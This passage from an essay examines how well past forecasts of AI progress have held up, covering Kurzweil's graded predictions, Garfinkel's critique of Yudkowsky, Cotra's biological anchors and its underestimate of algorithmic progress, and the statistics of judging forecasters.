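Rennie's examples show how the scores could differ so much. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009 and marked this as correct, although according to a 2008 market survey they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market and 6 per cent of the rest by 2015. He defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by saying that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. Rennie noticed that Kurzweil objected when critics read his predictions literally but relied on exact wording to defend them.

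The number of predictions in a passage depends on how a grader divides its sentences. In one passage, Kurzweil wrote that people would mainly use portable computers, which would be much lighter and thinner, come in many shapes and sizes, and commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. A grader who treats this as one prediction would call it partly right, while one who splits it into two, on portability and on jewellery, would score it 50 per cent. A grader who counts "lighter", "thinner", "many sizes" and "many shapes" separately, and leaves out the main claim about portable use, can give it four out of five.

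Forecasts should also be judged by how difficult they were. The French government began handing out free terminals in 1981, and by 1987 people in France were using nearly three million of them to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's admirers still credit him with foreseeing in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. A fairer test would compare his predictions with what a well-informed observer expected at the time, which none of these scores does. Armstrong's graders had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous, so their figure is better evidence of how much came true, but it is weak evidence of how much he foresaw that others did not.

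### Always twenty years away

Vinge quoted the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years. Vinge gave fixed calendar years so that his own forecast could not slide forwards in the same way.

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested Platt's complaint in 2012 on a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. After converting each of these dates to a single year, they found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They couldn't distinguish experts from non-experts by their dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict that AI will arrive shortly before they expect to die.

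Most of the dates in the table don't fit that pattern. Moravec was forecasting 40 or 50 years ahead in 1988, and Bostrom 35 years ahead in 1998. Kurzweil's 2029 was 30 years away when he first gave it, and he hasn't moved it since. Legg has kept to about 2028 since 2009. This consistency counts in Kurzweil's and Legg's favour, because a fixed date becomes easier to prove wrong with each passing year. But it doesn't show that hardware is a good guide, since Moravec used the same trend and moved his date by decades.

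Armstrong and Sotala's result is a warning about dates in general, but their sample limits what it can show. The 95 predictions came from people who chose to publish one, and someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to do so. Many of the predictions were also repeated or borrowed. The collection shows that a date an expert gives without a supporting argument deserves little trust, but it doesn't show that every method of arriving at a date is equally bad.

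### Garfinkel's critique of Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and many people took this seriously, partly because he had thought about the subject for so long. Garfinkel argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other clever people who had worked on AI risk for years.

Garfinkel began with the two forecasts that had clearly failed. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build that superintelligence, and the Singularity Institute began designing a programming language, Flare, for the purpose. Garfinkel then turned to claims that remained unsettled. In 2008, for example, Yudkowsky thought it at least plausible that a self-improving AI could raise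 economic output by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel thought this claim needed very strong arguments and found the ones given weak.

Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked. A reader asked in reply to *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* why he hadn't chosen a fairer set. Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and used the examples that came to mind. He dropped the claim that the examples were representative because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

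Other critics thought the early forecasts should hardly count. Yudkowsky asks readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and in his 2001 text he called the dates "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel's supporters answered that a prediction stays on someone's record even if they later disown the opinion behind it. Both points are fair, since the failures happened but a forecaster who has learned from them deserves more trust than one who has not. The dispute is over whether Yudkowsky has learned from them, and his critics found little sign that he had applied the lesson to his later AI forecasts.

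The strongest defence of Yudkowsky's record was that he took AI risk seriously long before most people did, and that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record. This is a good reason to read his arguments but a weaker reason to adopt his probabilities, because having an important idea early is a different skill from judging how likely it is to be true.

A failure rate also can't be calculated from a list of failures alone. If two forecasters each have six bad misses, but one made eight predictions and the other eighty, the first was wrong three quarters of the time and the second less than a tenth. Garfinkel showed that Yudkowsky had been confidently wrong about subjects very close to the one at issue. That justifies caution about his confidence, but it doesn't show that he was worse than his peers, because nobody had searched their old writing in the same way.

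### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, revived the practice of forecasting AI by comparison with the brain. She included the computing needed for training, which was the largest omission in earlier forecasts of this kind. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) summarised her report as giving a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. "Transformative" meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

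Cotra didn't know how much computing it would take to train such a system, so she used several biological comparisons, or anchors. For some, she assumed a network about as large as a brain, with the computation needed for training depending on whether it had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years. For another, she counted all the computation that animal nervous systems had done during evolution. She combined the anchors into one weighted distribution and compared it with growth in "effective compute", which is the number of operations available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them. She then calculated the wait in the same way as the older forecasts, but with effective compute in place of operations per second.

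*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026) revisits the inputs. It uses a comparison by John Crox, who checked Cotra's assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update against Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was 3. They also expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but physical compute alone grew that fast, and effective compute grew 10.7-fold.

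Alexander puts the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth rates, these corrections have very different effects:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 | 22 |
| Only physical computing corrected | 4.7 | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 12 |

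The first row, counted from 2020, gives 2042 rather than Cotra's 2052, largely because she expected growth to slow later. Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

A single score for Cotra's 2020 forecast would hide this pattern. Her least conventional premise held: companies soon spent vastly more on training, a possibility Moravec had dismissed. The error was mainly in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the input she said she had studied least. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's work on image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. She lowered this to 1.3 because she thought progress would be faster on a narrow, well-defined task than towards transformative AI. That adjustment caused about a third of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the source, because matching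 AlexNet was an easy target by then and left less room for improvement than the hardest problems did.

Some critics had spotted the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought algorithms would improve faster and objected that Cotra had used single values for growth rates instead of ranges. Ranges would have widened the final distribution and given more weight to early dates.

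Another objection is that some inputs could not have reflected progress in AI. *Open Thread 422* (2026) reports the commenter David Schneider-Joseph's criticism of Cotra's guess that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But she also assumed that algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, which makes them 190 times as efficient after twenty years, so the same answer can't be right for both 2000 and 2020.

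### Yudkowsky's attack and the later estimates

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He thought that knowing the brain's computing power barely helps predict when people will find a way to build AI, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. If deep learning needed until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find something better first. He therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra's median, whether or not current methods worked.

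Alexander credits that last argument but not the prediction of a new method. He found that, as of early 2026, progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computing and efficiency. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the models introduced from 2024 onwards, which improve their answers by writing out long reasoning first, were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter there countered that long reasoning had yielded about two years of progress almost free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. The change was important, but these models are still trained neural networks that improve with more computing, which is closer to Cotra's picture than to a method that makes her calculation irrelevant.

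*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes a better point about averaging. In a rough calculation with five factors, each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. The essay's own estimate of the number of American car dealerships, made this way, was ten times too low. Cancelling also requires the errors to be independent. If all five pointed the same way, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 32, and Cotra's errors mostly did point the same way.

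The essay also objects to the evolutionary anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90 per cent of the computation. It compares including this anchor to making an economic forecast with the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens at opposite extremes. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same median. His answer defends the median but not the spread. If an anchor has little to do with how anyone would build AI, averaging it in widens the distribution without making it better informed.

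Neither 2031 nor 2052 has arrived, yet both sides write as though Cotra had been proved wrong and Yudkowsky right. People mostly judge her 2052 median by newer forecasts. But anyone can check the growth rates, and they are good evidence that 2052 was too late. Yudkowsky gave much less to check. In 2021 he declined to state probabilities, fearing that they would be worse than his intuitions. The closest he came to a number was a half-serious bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would end the world by 2030, which is a different event from AI reaching human level.

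Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. AI researchers also changed their forecasts. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. But for the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date in the 2023 survey was 2116. The 69-year difference between the two wordings is about five times the 13-year change between the surveys.

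The same problem makes recent estimates hard to compare. Alexander described the range of views in early 2026 as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported later medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with strong forecasting records, assuming the milestone is reached this century. But the survey question was about AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's breakthroughs in mathematics.

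### What a correct date would prove

If a language model passes the Turing test in 2029, Kurzweil could win his bet with Kapor despite having been wrong about how it would happen. He expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain first, and he expected computers to be far faster than they are.

A correct date is weak evidence for the reasoning behind it because wrong reasoning often produces correct dates too. Suppose a reader gives a forecaster's mechanism a 30 per cent chance of being right. A right mechanism would put the date within five years of the truth 40 per cent of the time, and a wrong one would do so by luck 20 per cent of the time. After a hit, the chance that the mechanism is right rises to

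(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 46 per cent.

It is still more likely wrong than right. Checking the mechanism by looking at chip prices, budgets or brain scans is much more informative and doesn't require waiting for the forecast date.

Fame adds to the problem because readers remember the forecasts that turn out nearly right. With 95 published dates for human-level AI, several will be close whenever it arrives. If AI had stalled in 2015, Lanier's essay might now be better known than Kurzweil's books. Contributors to the same online discussions as Yudkowsky gave dates that hardly anyone quotes, including a median near the end of this century. The table above has the same bias, since it covers people whose forecasts became famous.

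The forecasters were not independent of one another. Vinge cited Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Bostrom used it as his lower bound. Most of the open forecasts also depend on a single event, the arrival of human-level AI, so they will all look good or bad together.

Even seven unrelated forecasts would show little about calibration. A forecaster whose "90 per cent" claims come true 90 per cent of the time has about a 48 per cent chance of getting all seven right, while one whose "90 per cent" claims come true only 70 per cent of the time still has an 8 per cent chance. Telling the two apart reliably takes dozens of forecasts, each with a stated probability and a separate outcome. Such records exist for elections and economic data, but none of the early writers on AI left one, so we can identify particular mistakes in their reasoning but can't rank them as forecasters.
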